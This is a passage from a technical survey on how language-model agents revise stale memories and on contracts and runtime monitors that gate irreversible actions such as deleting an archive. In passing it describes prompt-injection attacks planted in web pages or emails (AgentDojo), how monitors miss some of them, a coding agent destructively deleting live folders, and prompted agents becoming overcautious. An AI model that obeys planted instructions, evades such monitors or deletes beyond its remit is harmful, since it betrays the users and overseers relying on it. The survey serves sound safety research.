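A truth maintenance system can follow only the justifications it receives. For the archive, somebody has to write the rule that deletion is safe if a complete copy exists and the archive has no users. They also have to think of exceptions, such as a court order to preserve the files or a program that reads them once a year. If the rule omits an exception, learning about it won't change the conclusion.

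In 1982 Doyle wrote that AI had already produced a discipline for extracting the facts that experts use but never write down. Belief-desire-intention agents, which store goals and plans as well as beliefs, also relied heavily on plans written by hand.

According to De Kleer, the designer must also decide which assumptions to represent and which justifications the system might later need to withdraw. Each withdrawable justification gets an extra assumption that the system can reject, because removing a justification directly could mean recomputing every label. The designer also has to make sure two versions of the same statement share a node. Otherwise the system might withdraw "nobody uses the archive" and leave "the archive is unused" in place.

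A language model can do much of this work in a few seconds. It can read the colleague's message, draw a conclusion, list its premises and suggest exceptions. It can also recognize that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which programs of the 1980s could do only if someone had written rules for it. Some recent agent memories use models to record such dependencies.

Checking the links then takes the most work. An expert who writes a few hundred rules by hand can consider each one, but nobody is likely to read the thousands of links that a model writes during a long job. Models can make many mistakes in similar decisions, such as whether a new observation reinforces an old fact or replaces it. If a model leaves out a link, the agent keeps believing "safe to delete" after its premise has failed. If it adds a false one, the agent withdraws a sound conclusion for no reason. A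 truth maintenance system would act on both mistakes, because it processes only symbols and can't check whether a premise supports its conclusion.

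## Can language-model agents withdraw conclusions whose premises have failed?

Suppose the developer of the copying program announces in May that the version the agent used skips some folders. Because the notice mentions only the program, a request to delete the archive will probably retrieve "safe to delete" but not the notice. A truth maintenance system would withdraw the conclusion if somebody had recorded its justification. Most agents built on language models have no such record, so either the model must detect the connection itself or the software around it must find and store the links between statements. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026.

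### Changes that nobody spells out

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information makes an old memory obsolete. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day. Months later, they mention a broken leg but don't bring up cycling. An assistant planning their commute that week should no longer suggest the bike.

The benchmark hides 400 such pairs of messages in long chat histories. In the simpler pairs, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the "propagated" pairs, such as the broken leg, a change in one thing affects another. Each pair comes with three tasks:

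- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes the old situation, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
- a request that depends on the current situation without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for the week

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of nine plain models, scored 55.2% overall. It answered 92% of the direct questions correctly for the simpler pairs and 69% for the propagated pairs. When the request assumed the old situation, these scores fell to 30% and 14%. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

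Adding a memory product helped little. Four of the five that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%, about the same as GPT-4o mini, the small model they ran on, scored without any memory. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. It retrieved the new message for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in more than half of those cases. LightMem had often compared the two messages when the new one arrived, yet it marked for updating only 3.3% of the old entries it examined.

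Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision as soon as a message arrives. A model identifies which areas of the user's life the message could affect, then labels each old memory in those areas as still valid, stale, needing replacement or unresolved. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem scored 68.0%. It was weakest on requests that depend on the current situation without mentioning it, scoring 32% and 43% on the two kinds of pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on the same requests without a memory system.

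### A failure announced somewhere else

The plain models in STALE had both messages in their context, but an agent that retrieves ten records from a large store may have only one of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, call this problem the non-locality of invalidation. A failure is reported at the root of a chain of dependencies, and the damage appears several steps down the chain.

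In the paper's main example, an agent verifies software before publishing it. In session 1 it checks the library grouse v2, the model aspen v3 that the library uses, and the signing key onyx v4 that the model depends on. All three pass, and the agent's memory stores the results. In session 23 the user mentions a security notice saying that onyx v4 has been revoked. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. Every record in the agent's memory was true when it was written, but the search returns the library's passing result and nothing about the key, so the agent publishes a library that no longer passes.

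The rule for whether an object v passes at time t is

pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ ⋀ pass_t(u), for every u that v rests on.

Here own_t(v) is true as long as nobody has revoked or withdrawn v itself. The library's distance from the failure is the number of links between them, which is two.

Wang and colleagues' Observation 1 explains why a smarter model can't solve this by reading more carefully. Imagine two stores that differ only in whether they record that the key has failed. If the request retrieves the same records from both, and none of them concerns the key, the model receives the same text in both cases, so it will make the same decision or choose between decisions with the same probabilities. But the right decision is to publish the library unless the key has failed. To be right in both cases, the model has to check the library again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

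The argument applies to an agent that receives one batch of records and decides before using any tools. An agent that could search its memory repeatedly might look up what the library uses, then look up the key and find that it had been revoked. That would work only if the store contained those relations and the agent followed them.

### How Tether withdraws a verdict

When an agent reaches a verdict, the reasons for it are usually in view. When one of those reasons fails, the verdict usually isn't. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, therefore records the reasons immediately and uses them later:

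1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten related records, and writes new records. A verdict can be true (passed), false (failed) or null (not established). The model may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one.
2. Each verdict has a field called derived_from, which lists the exact versions it rests on. The verdict on grouse v2 lists aspen v3, and the verdict on aspen v3 lists onyx v4.
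3. When a request arrives, an ordinary program follows these links through the entire store. It looks for passing verdicts that rest, directly or through a chain, on something that has failed or is unsettled. It also picks out verdicts that rest on an old version of something when the store mentions a newer one.
4. The agent sees null instead of true for those verdicts. The stored records don't change, and the agent never sees the links.

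The agent then has to check grouse v2 again before publishing it. Null is a better value than false because the program has found only that the reasons for the pass no longer hold. A newer version of the model doesn't prove that the old one is bad, and a link may be wrong. Doyle's label "out" meant the same as null does here.

In the archive example, the belief "safe to delete" would list "the copy is complete" among its reasons, and that belief would in turn list the version of the copying program. The developer's notice would then make "safe to delete" unsettled, even though the notice doesn't mention the archive.

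The search for failed reasons takes about 0.07 milliseconds and needs no language model. Wang and colleagues also tried other uses of the same links. When they wrote the nulls permanently into the store, the model maintaining it later changed 53 of them back to true, and the agent published more failing objects. Showing the agent the records behind each verdict saved some checks but was also less safe than withdrawing the verdicts.

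### Results on Fallout

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built Fallout, a program that generates simulated work histories. The main test has 60 histories from software, research and manufacturing, each with 24 to 33 sessions. Each failure appears at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and any notice names only the object that failed. An agent without memory recorded each history once, so every memory system worked from the same conversations.

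The agents then had to publish or hold each of 2,903 objects. They were told to reuse what was already established in memory and check only the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna served as the agent and ran the memory systems. The "flat" memory in the table is Tether without the links.

| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure (%) | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0 | 1.00 |
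| Flat | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Flat, with all verdicts flushed after a failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

The percentages cover only the 1,364 objects that had failed because of something upstream. Tether let four of them through and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

With the flat memory, the agent wrongly published 844 of these objects. In 645 cases it had seen nothing about the object that had failed, which is the situation in Observation 1. In the other 199, it had a record about the failed object in view but didn't make the connection. A better reader could have avoided some of those mistakes, but the agent still published 25% of the failing objects when the researchers let both it and the model that wrote the memory see the whole store.

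A-Mem, which links notes on related subjects, and Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, look fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most objects. In a separate test with stricter instructions to trust memory, the agent published 37% of the failing objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things, but "this key has been revoked" involves only one. For 56 of 240 revocations, it recorded no fact about the failed object.

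Discarding every earlier verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Failures in Fallout come late and close together, which favours this method. In a system where something fails every day, the agent would end up checking almost everything.

Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, always because a newer version of something had appeared. A successful new check doesn't clear this trigger, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the old version.

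### Who supplies the links

In the main Fallout test, the user states what each object depends on in the same message that asks for the check, and Tether's model recovered 99.8% of these links. Other systems obtain their links differently, which affects what we can conclude from their results. Yiqi Wang is first author of the Tether paper and of the papers on PACMI and StateGraph below, so these aren't three independent lines of evidence.

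*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses links between memories that people had already marked. Each of its 100 test cases has six memories, three of which form a chain. When new evidence replaces the first memory in the chain, PACMI marks the second as needing verification and keeps the third for historical questions only. It answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

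Following the links accounted for little of that lead. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question lowered accuracy to 83%. There were only seven records and the model could see five at a time, so it usually had the new evidence anyway. This makes PACMI a poor test of the problem in Observation 1. According to the paper, extracting the links from ordinary text remains unsolved.

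*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify each utterance in a conversation as one of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, undermining or revising, and to identify the earlier statements it involves. A conventional program then updates a map of which statements depend on which, and accepts a new statement only if everything it depends on still stands.

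When He and colleagues supplied the correct links, the program found exactly the right set of affected conclusions in all 64 test scenarios. A version that followed only one link at a time succeeded in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it was shown just the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to find the chain in 51,000 tokens of text. Once the links are written down, a program can follow them easily and a model can usually manage it, but the program is much faster and cheaper.

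Classifying the conversation was harder. He and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. On a 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.91 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59. At the four turns where the status of an idea changed, Claude identified exactly the right operations only 30% of the time. These scores measure the operations and don't show how many links the models found.

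The benefit also depended on how clearly the text was structured. On streams of numbered facts, where it is fairly clear which fact replaces which, the system answered 64–74% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 4–13% for ordinary retrieval. On long open-ended conversations in which a premise had changed, the average score rose only from 0.202 to 0.249.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for affected memories only when an agent needs them. In its tests, an agent leaves a team, four others change the shared work, and the agent comes back. A broad scan then pairs events with the returning agent's memories that they might undermine, and a second step checks each pair against the evidence.

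On the propagated cases from STALE, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, and the best alternative in the main comparison scored 30.0%. Without the step that finds these indirect effects, TRACE scored 25.8 points lower. It gave no consistent benefit on another benchmark where updates explicitly replaced old information. On a smaller sample from STALE, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE scored 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. TRACE had particular trouble with long absences, and its score on that sample fell from 73.3% in the "early" group of cases to 43.3% in the "late" group.

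StateGraph, described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), comes closest to building a full set of justifications from ordinary conversation. It first collects pairs of statements that might be linked, using clues such as a shared subject, words like "because", or a tool that used one statement to produce the other. For each pair, a model then judges whether the other statement would still hold if the premise were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same.

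In StateGraph, a dependency is strict if the premise is essential to the inference. If that premise later fails, StateGraph withdraws the dependent statement unless it has independent support. If the premise adds support but isn't essential, the dependency is weak, and the premise's failure makes the statement at most uncertain. StateGraph doesn't link a premise to a statement that its failure wouldn't affect, even if the two concern similar subjects. For example, if a user is free on Friday afternoon, a meeting at three is feasible. If the agent then learns that the user has a flight that afternoon, it should withdraw that conclusion but leave the meeting's agenda unchanged.

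The researchers wrote the 50 test cases themselves. StateGraph's search for possible links found 62.5% of the true ones, and its final set of links had an F1 score of 61.7%. It still scored 79.5% on identifying which conclusions to withdraw, compared with 64.3% for a reimplementation of CUPMem. It can do better on conclusions than on links because a wrong link matters only if it changes a statement's status.

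Removing the counterfactual question raised the share of statements wrongly withdrawn from 5.2% to 19.0%. But the same model proposes the links and tests them, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The researchers also ran no significance tests and no longer know how many times they ran each configuration.

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory system that never overwrites a record. A new version supersedes the old one, and a movable tag points to the current version. Records can have "depends on" links, which the AnalyzeImpact function follows to list conclusions that may need review.

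Park claims that Kumiho satisfies most of the basic AGM principles for revising beliefs, and two principles for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment. Park rejects Recovery, the principle that the Cleopatra counterexample challenges, and does not settle whether Kumiho satisfies two further AGM principles. The proof covers only simple statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Kumiho also passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of these principles.

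Relevance and Core-Retainment, like AGM's minimal change, limit what a system may remove. Kumiho can therefore satisfy them and still keep the conclusion "safe to delete" after its premises fail, if nobody has linked it to those premises. Almeida and Casals add that the original AGM principles don't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, which matters for a memory that changes many times a day.

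### Missing links and false links

Tether's results were much worse in another version of Fallout, where the links were harder to collect because the user sometimes stated what an object depended on in a different session from the check.

| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded (%) | Objects published despite an upstream failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100 | 0.6 |
| In an earlier session | 84.0 | 9.4 |
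| In a later session | 65.8 | 22.1 |

The problem from Observation 1 now occurred during writing instead of reading. When the dependencies came before the verdict, the model that wrote the verdict recorded all 274 links whose statements it had retrieved and none of the 52 whose statements it hadn't. When the dependencies came after the verdict, the model often saw the old verdict but didn't add the link.

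Missing links accounted for nearly all the failing objects that the agent published. It published 40 of the 81 whose chain was missing a link, compared with one of the 370 whose chain was complete. When the researchers filled in every link the user had stated, the overall share of failing objects that this version published fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

False links did much less harm than missing ones. In the main test, randomly removing 10% of Tether's links raised the share of failing objects that the agent published from 0.3% to 10.5%. Longer chains are more vulnerable because losing any one link breaks them. Adding false links equal to 20% of the real ones left safety unchanged but doubled the number of checks per sound object, from 0.15 to 0.30. A designer should therefore record doubtful links whenever rechecking is easy. If a conclusion can no longer be checked, for example because the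 only colleague who could confirm it has left the company, a false link could make the agent permanently give up something true.

An agent can also miss that a premise has failed. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether published 30% of the objects that had upstream failures. About half of those mistakes involved a missing link, and the rest came from failures the model had never recorded. In a test with real security notices for the Go programming language, GPT-6 Luna recovered 99.4% of the dependencies, because Go projects list them in a standard file. But when the user mentioned a notice in passing while asking for something else, the model recorded a failure for only one of 12 notices.

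Still, following the links is already fast and accurate, and the largest losses with a capable model come from finding them. Even people don't always agree on what depends on what. Two sets of labels for some of the StateGraph cases had an agreement of 0.56 on the type of dependency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All of Fallout's dependencies are stated outright, but people may never write down that deleting the archive depends on the version of the copying program.

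If a knowledge base has incomplete links between premises and conclusions, a conclusion may still stand only because nobody recorded its link to a premise that has failed. Wang and colleagues advise an agent with incomplete links to verify everything if even one failure would be unacceptable.

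## What does a goal contract contain?

A goal contract specifies what an agent must check before doing anything irreversible. For the archive, the contract replaces the instruction "delete it once it has been safely copied" with a deadline, a procedure for handling failure, and conditions that a program can test.

### Where the parts come from

Preconditions and postconditions come from attempts to prove that computer programs are correct. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces this work back to papers by Alan Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967. In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave axioms and rules of inference for such proofs. Programmers now write the basic statement, a *Hoare triple*, as

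{P} C {Q}

The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a valid triple. A triple doesn't cover a program that never finishes, which is one reason an agent's contract needs a deadline.

*Design by contract*, which Bertrand Meyer introduced for programs built from many components, uses the same conditions to divide responsibility. The caller must ensure the precondition holds, and the component must then make the postcondition true. Each component also has invariants, which it may break during an operation if it restores them by the end. An agent must not break a condition such as "nothing else is deleted" even temporarily, because it may be unable to restore a deleted file.

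Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that Meyer's approach assumes identical inputs always give identical outputs. An agent may take a different route each time, so Song's contracts accept a range of outcomes, including declining to act and handing the decision to a person.

STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, describes each action by its preconditions and its effects, which are the statements the action makes true or false. A planner looks for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when it runs and the goal holds at the end. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes agent tools in a similar way. An action can require a condition, establish it, invalidate it or only observe it. Deleting a folder invalidates "the folder exists", while listing the server's contents only shows the agent whether the folder is there.

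In a belief-desire-intention agent, a plan has a goal that triggers it, a list of actions and a context, which is a precondition on the agent's beliefs. *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2022) extends a language for such agents so that a context can distinguish what the agent knows from what it considers possible. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's observations, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid sees an obstacle below it, which fits two locations on its map. The target is to the left of one location and to the right of the other. The agent doesn't know which way to go, so it uses a plan that only requires a direction to be possible. That is reasonable for a step on a grid, but a plan that deletes an archive should require knowledge.

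*Assume-guarantee contracts* come from the design of systems that combine software with physical machinery. They separate what a component may assume about its surroundings (A) from what it must guarantee (G). A component M meets the contract if each of its possible behaviors either keeps the guarantee or occurs when the assumption is false:

behaviors of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent may assume that another service supplies valid authorization data, and it must keep refunds within the authorized limit. If the data is wrong, the service is at fault.

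### The contract for the archive

| Part | Condition | How a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A restore test passed on this copy | Find the test result and compare the checksum recorded then with the copy's checksum now |
| Postcondition | The archive is gone from the old server, and the copy's checksum is unchanged | Look for the archive's files and recompute the checksum |
| Invariant | Nothing else is deleted | Before each deletion, find the target's real location and refuse anything outside the archive |
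| Deadline | The work ends by 6 p.m. on Friday | Read the clock |
| On failure | Stop deleting, keep the copy and notify the person responsible | Confirm that deletions have stopped and the message was sent |

A restore test loads the files from the copy onto an empty machine and compares them with the originals. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the contents changes the code. Recording the copy's checksum with the test result prevents the agent from relying on a test of an earlier copy.

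Each condition rules out something the others would allow. Only the invariant stops an agent from satisfying the postcondition by erasing the entire old server. Without the precondition, the agent could delete the archive and then discover that the copy was unreadable. The postcondition would still hold, because a damaged copy keeps the same checksum as long as nobody modifies it.

A program can usually check an invariant only between tool calls, and one call can delete thousands of files. The coding agent that followed junctions into live folders did its damage in under two minutes, so a check afterwards would only have shown what was lost. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes a clean failure, in which a program refuses an action and the agent can try something else, from a silent one, in which the action goes ahead with the wrong effect. Checking the real location of each target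 before acting turns silent failures into clean ones. The paper assumes that the agent is mistaken and isn't trying to get around the check.

A program can check every condition in this contract, but that isn't true of all goals. *Lean4Agent* (2026) counted 1,460 conditions in a set of agent workflows and found that programs could check 1,302 of them. The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a software fix was complete. The contract for the archive has no condition about whether anyone still uses the archive, because that wasn't part of the request.

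### Deadlines and failures

*Agent Contracts* (2026) includes time and resource limits in the contract. It notes that stopping a model partway through a response would need support from the model's provider. A deadline for the archive is easier to enforce, because the deletion tool can refuse new calls after 6 p.m. If the deadline passes before the agent has deleted anything, the only harm to the company is that the files keep taking up disk space.

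For failures, Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a contract as

C = (P, I, G, R)

P contains the preconditions, and I contains the invariants. G contains governance policies, such as limits on spending or on which tools the agent may use, and R contains recovery procedures. (This G is not the guarantee in an assume-guarantee contract.) Some invariants and policies are hard, so a single violation breaks the contract. Others are soft, and the agent may violate them briefly if it recovers. A rule about a support agent's tone could be soft, but "nothing else is deleted" has to be hard.

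An agent meets the contract to the standard (p, δ, k) if two things hold, each with probability at least p. It never violates a hard condition, and whenever the share of soft conditions it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers within k steps.

Bhardwaj tested these contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts complied with the hard conditions 88% to 100% of the time. The software also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but this difference is almost guaranteed, since those agents had nothing to detect violations with.

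*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues against automatic recovery that loosens a limit after a violation, because an attacker could trigger violations on purpose until the limit was loose enough. A wrongly blocked action can go ahead after a person reviews it, but some harm is permanent. The archive contract follows this advice by stopping the work and notifying a person, rather than letting the agent settle for a weaker restore test.

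When several agents share a job, one agent's postcondition can serve as the next one's precondition. Multiplying the agents' individual rates gives the reliability of the whole arrangement only if the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested for independence in 18,000 two-agent missions. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which either did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. If the company had a second agent repeat the restore test as a safeguard, a copy of the first agent would add much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

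### Preconditions that require a status

So far, the precondition is that a restore test passed. A program usually has to check this by consulting a record, so the precondition can also specify the record's labels, requiring that its status be "fact" and its origin be the testing tool. An assumption that the test passed or a colleague's message about it wouldn't count.

Song gives each required piece of evidence one of four labels:

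- resolved: the lookup returned a value
- empty match: the lookup worked but found nothing
- lookup error: the lookup failed
- stale: the information is too old

If a required item isn't resolved, the agent must name the missing item and either decline to act or pass the decision to a person. It must not treat a failed lookup as "no". Suppose the company adds the condition that nobody has opened the archive in the past month. If the server that holds the access log is down, the agent can't tell whether the condition is met. If the log is available but empty, the contract must specify whether that counts as evidence that nobody opened the archive.

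A program can also check the environment directly instead of relying on the agent's records. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) query the live database before any call that would change it, then allow or reject the call without consulting another model. *StateMirror* (2026) applies the idea to conditions that an action assumes but nobody has written down. For example, editing a file assumes that the file exists. The system checks these conditions against the actual workspace and flags the action if any are false.

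Where the program enforces the precondition also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a rule that an agent must log a successful verification before it changes any data. One version divided the work into phases and restricted what the agent could do in each. The agent still made 4.4% of its changes too early, about the same as with no enforcement (4.3%), and succeeded on only 20.0% of tasks. When another version checked the rule at each tool call, the agent made none of its 467 changes too early and succeeded on 49.0% of tasks, compared with 46.2% without enforcement.

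### Postconditions that decide what becomes a fact

After the agent calls the deletion tool, the postcondition determines what the knowledge base may record. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a verifier that only reads the system's state and returns true, false or unknown. Some storage systems are slow to show changes, so deleted files may remain visible for a minute. Until the verifier returns true, the knowledge base should record "the archive is gone" as an open question, even if the deletion tool reported success.

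ToolGate builds this rule into every tool call. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, keep a "trusted state" S, a list of entries that each have a name, a value and a type. Each tool t has its own Hoare triple, {P_t} t {Q_t}, and a call goes through these steps:

1. The language model describes the kind of tool it needs, and the system finds the ten most suitable ones.
2. The system removes any tool whose precondition P_t is false in the current state.
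3. It runs one of the remaining tools and gets a result r.
4. It checks r against the postcondition Q_t. If r passes, the system adds it to the trusted state. If r fails, the state stays as it was and the system tries another tool.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services. ToolChain* is the strongest competing method.

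| Version | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Without preconditions | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| Without postconditions | 30.9 | 46.2 |
| Without either | 27.2 | 37.6 |
| ToolChain* | 34.2 | 51.5 |

ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is small. Each of the three groups has only 33 to 45 tasks, so with GPT-5.2 the lead is two or three tasks per group. Removing the checks has a larger effect, which appears with both models. Postconditions contributed more than preconditions, although they rejected fewer calls. Preconditions blocked 17.6% of all calls, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier. Postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%, and over half of these results were empty even though the tool had often reported success.

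ToolGate's trusted state can contain wrong or unchecked information. In the examples Liu and colleagues publish, the postconditions check only whether a result has the right fields and types. One weather service correctly returned the temperature and "sunny" for New York, but ToolGate discarded the result because it didn't include the humidity, which the user hadn't asked about. A wrong temperature would have passed if the result had the right fields and types. The state also starts with details from the user's request that no tool has checked.

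ToolGate's last step would also be risky for a deletion. If the tool deletes the archive but returns a malformed reply, ToolGate discards the reply and leaves the trusted state unchanged, so that state still lists the archive. A contract for a tool with side effects therefore needs a postcondition on those effects as well as one on the tool's reply.

### Conditions on the order of events

Some rules concern the order of actions. A restore test and a deletion may both be permitted, but the test has to come first. Xiao and colleagues write such rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Let D mean that the agent calls the deletion tool, and R that a restore test returns "passed". The rule is then

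(¬D U R) ∨ G ¬D

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "at every step". The formula means that the agent deletes nothing until a restore test has passed, or it never deletes anything. The second half is necessary because "until" requires the test to pass eventually. Without the second half, an agent that never ran the test and deleted nothing would violate the rule.

This formula stops restricting the agent once a test has passed, even if somebody later changes the copy, so a second rule has to require a new test after every change.

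The ContrAgent system translates each contract into a small program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and updates its verdict after each one. A contract can include, for example, the assumption that nobody else changes the copy.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good | The agent hasn't run the test or deleted anything |
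| Failed | The guarantee has failed for good, but the assumption hasn't | The agent tries to delete the archive before a test has passed |
| Idle | The assumption has failed for good | Another team overwrites the copy |

A contract can be active while the agent still has required steps to complete. If a rule requires the agent to send a confirmation message at some point after the deletion, the contract stays active until the session ends, and fails then if the agent hasn't sent the message. A deadline makes it possible to detect the failure sooner.

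An idle assume-guarantee contract, by definition, no longer restricts the agent, so it would allow the agent to delete the archive just after another team had ruined the copy. ContrAgent's monitor intervenes on idle verdicts as well as failed ones, but making "the copy is intact" a precondition is still safer than making it an assumption. When the monitor blocks a call, it can send the agent instructions on what to do first, redirect it to a safer action or refer the decision to a person.

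Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven fields, such as banking and healthcare.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed (%) | Forbidden tasks blocked (%) | Extra time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91 | 32 | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 0.905 |
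| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 | 1.34 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 0.135 |

With the procedure in its prompt, the agent became too cautious, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of it. With a weaker model, the blocking rate fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, though the weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

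The contracts did worse on recordings of other models, missing about a quarter of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged less than 1% of the safe runs.

Three more experiments used recordings. AgentDojo contains attacks that place instructions for the agent in a web page or email. Contracts written without knowledge of these attacks would have reduced the attacks' success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks the contracts missed involved no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls couldn't have stopped them. On R-Judge, where the task is to judge whether recorded agent behavior was safe, the contracts had an F1 score of 91.8%, slightly above the human baseline of about 89%.

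In τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Of the runs by Claude 3.7 that met this standard, 97% to 99% violated at least one procedural rule. Almost all of them broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is a minor violation. o4-mini often made a more serious one by acting on a phone customer's account before looking up how much data the customer had used. An overseer needs to know which rule an agent broke, because a count of violations doesn't distinguish minor ones from serious ones.

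### Checking the plan before it runs

A monitor that examines one call at a time may stop an agent halfway through a job with no permitted way to finish. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to prevent this by checking the whole plan first. A language model writes the plan as a flowchart, in which each step calls a tool and each branch has a condition. A program called Dafny then tries to prove three things: every call meets its tool's precondition, the plan can't get stuck, and every route through it follows the policy. For the first, it has to show at each step s that

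Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

where Σ(s) is everything known by that step, g is the condition on the branch, and P is the precondition of the next tool. A plan for the archive would pass if it deleted only on the branch where the restore test had passed. If both branches led to a deletion, Dafny would reject the plan before the agent had touched anything. The model gets up to eight attempts to repair a rejected plan.

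The check can also confirm that the plan includes required later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. But the proof holds only if the tools work as their contracts describe, and the agent may depart from the plan, so Soteria also checks every call at runtime. It blocks any call that would violate a rule and shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run because the proof no longer applies.

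He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, which has long tasks involving files and documents. These are the results for two of the models, in percent of tasks:

| Model and tasks | No guard, completed | No guard, completed without a violation | Soteria, completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
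| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Toolathlon | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

Soteria had no violations on any task, largely because it blocks every call that would break the rules the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence. With Opus, Soteria completed far more airline and retail tasks than the unguarded agent, even counting the unguarded agent's violations as successes. On Toolathlon it completed fewer, so the rules kept it from finishing some tasks there.

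The team also ran Bhardwaj's contracts on the same tasks. On the airline tasks, the contracts raised the share of runs without a violation from 64% to 90% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 82% to 84% with Opus. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more runs had violations under the contracts than with no guard.

It is less clear how much of Soteria's gain comes from the proof. On the airline tasks, adding verification to an unverified plan raised success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4 mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Building plans from reusable parts that Dafny had already checked raised the two models to 50% and 38%, and adding the runtime monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. The team didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, and that combination might have done nearly as well for less money. With Opus, Soteria cost about 80 cents per airline task, versus 32 cents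 for the unguarded agent, mainly because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The archive job would probably need only one plan. Toolathlon tasks also needed only one, and on them Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent with Opus.

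## Who checks the contract, and what does the check guarantee?

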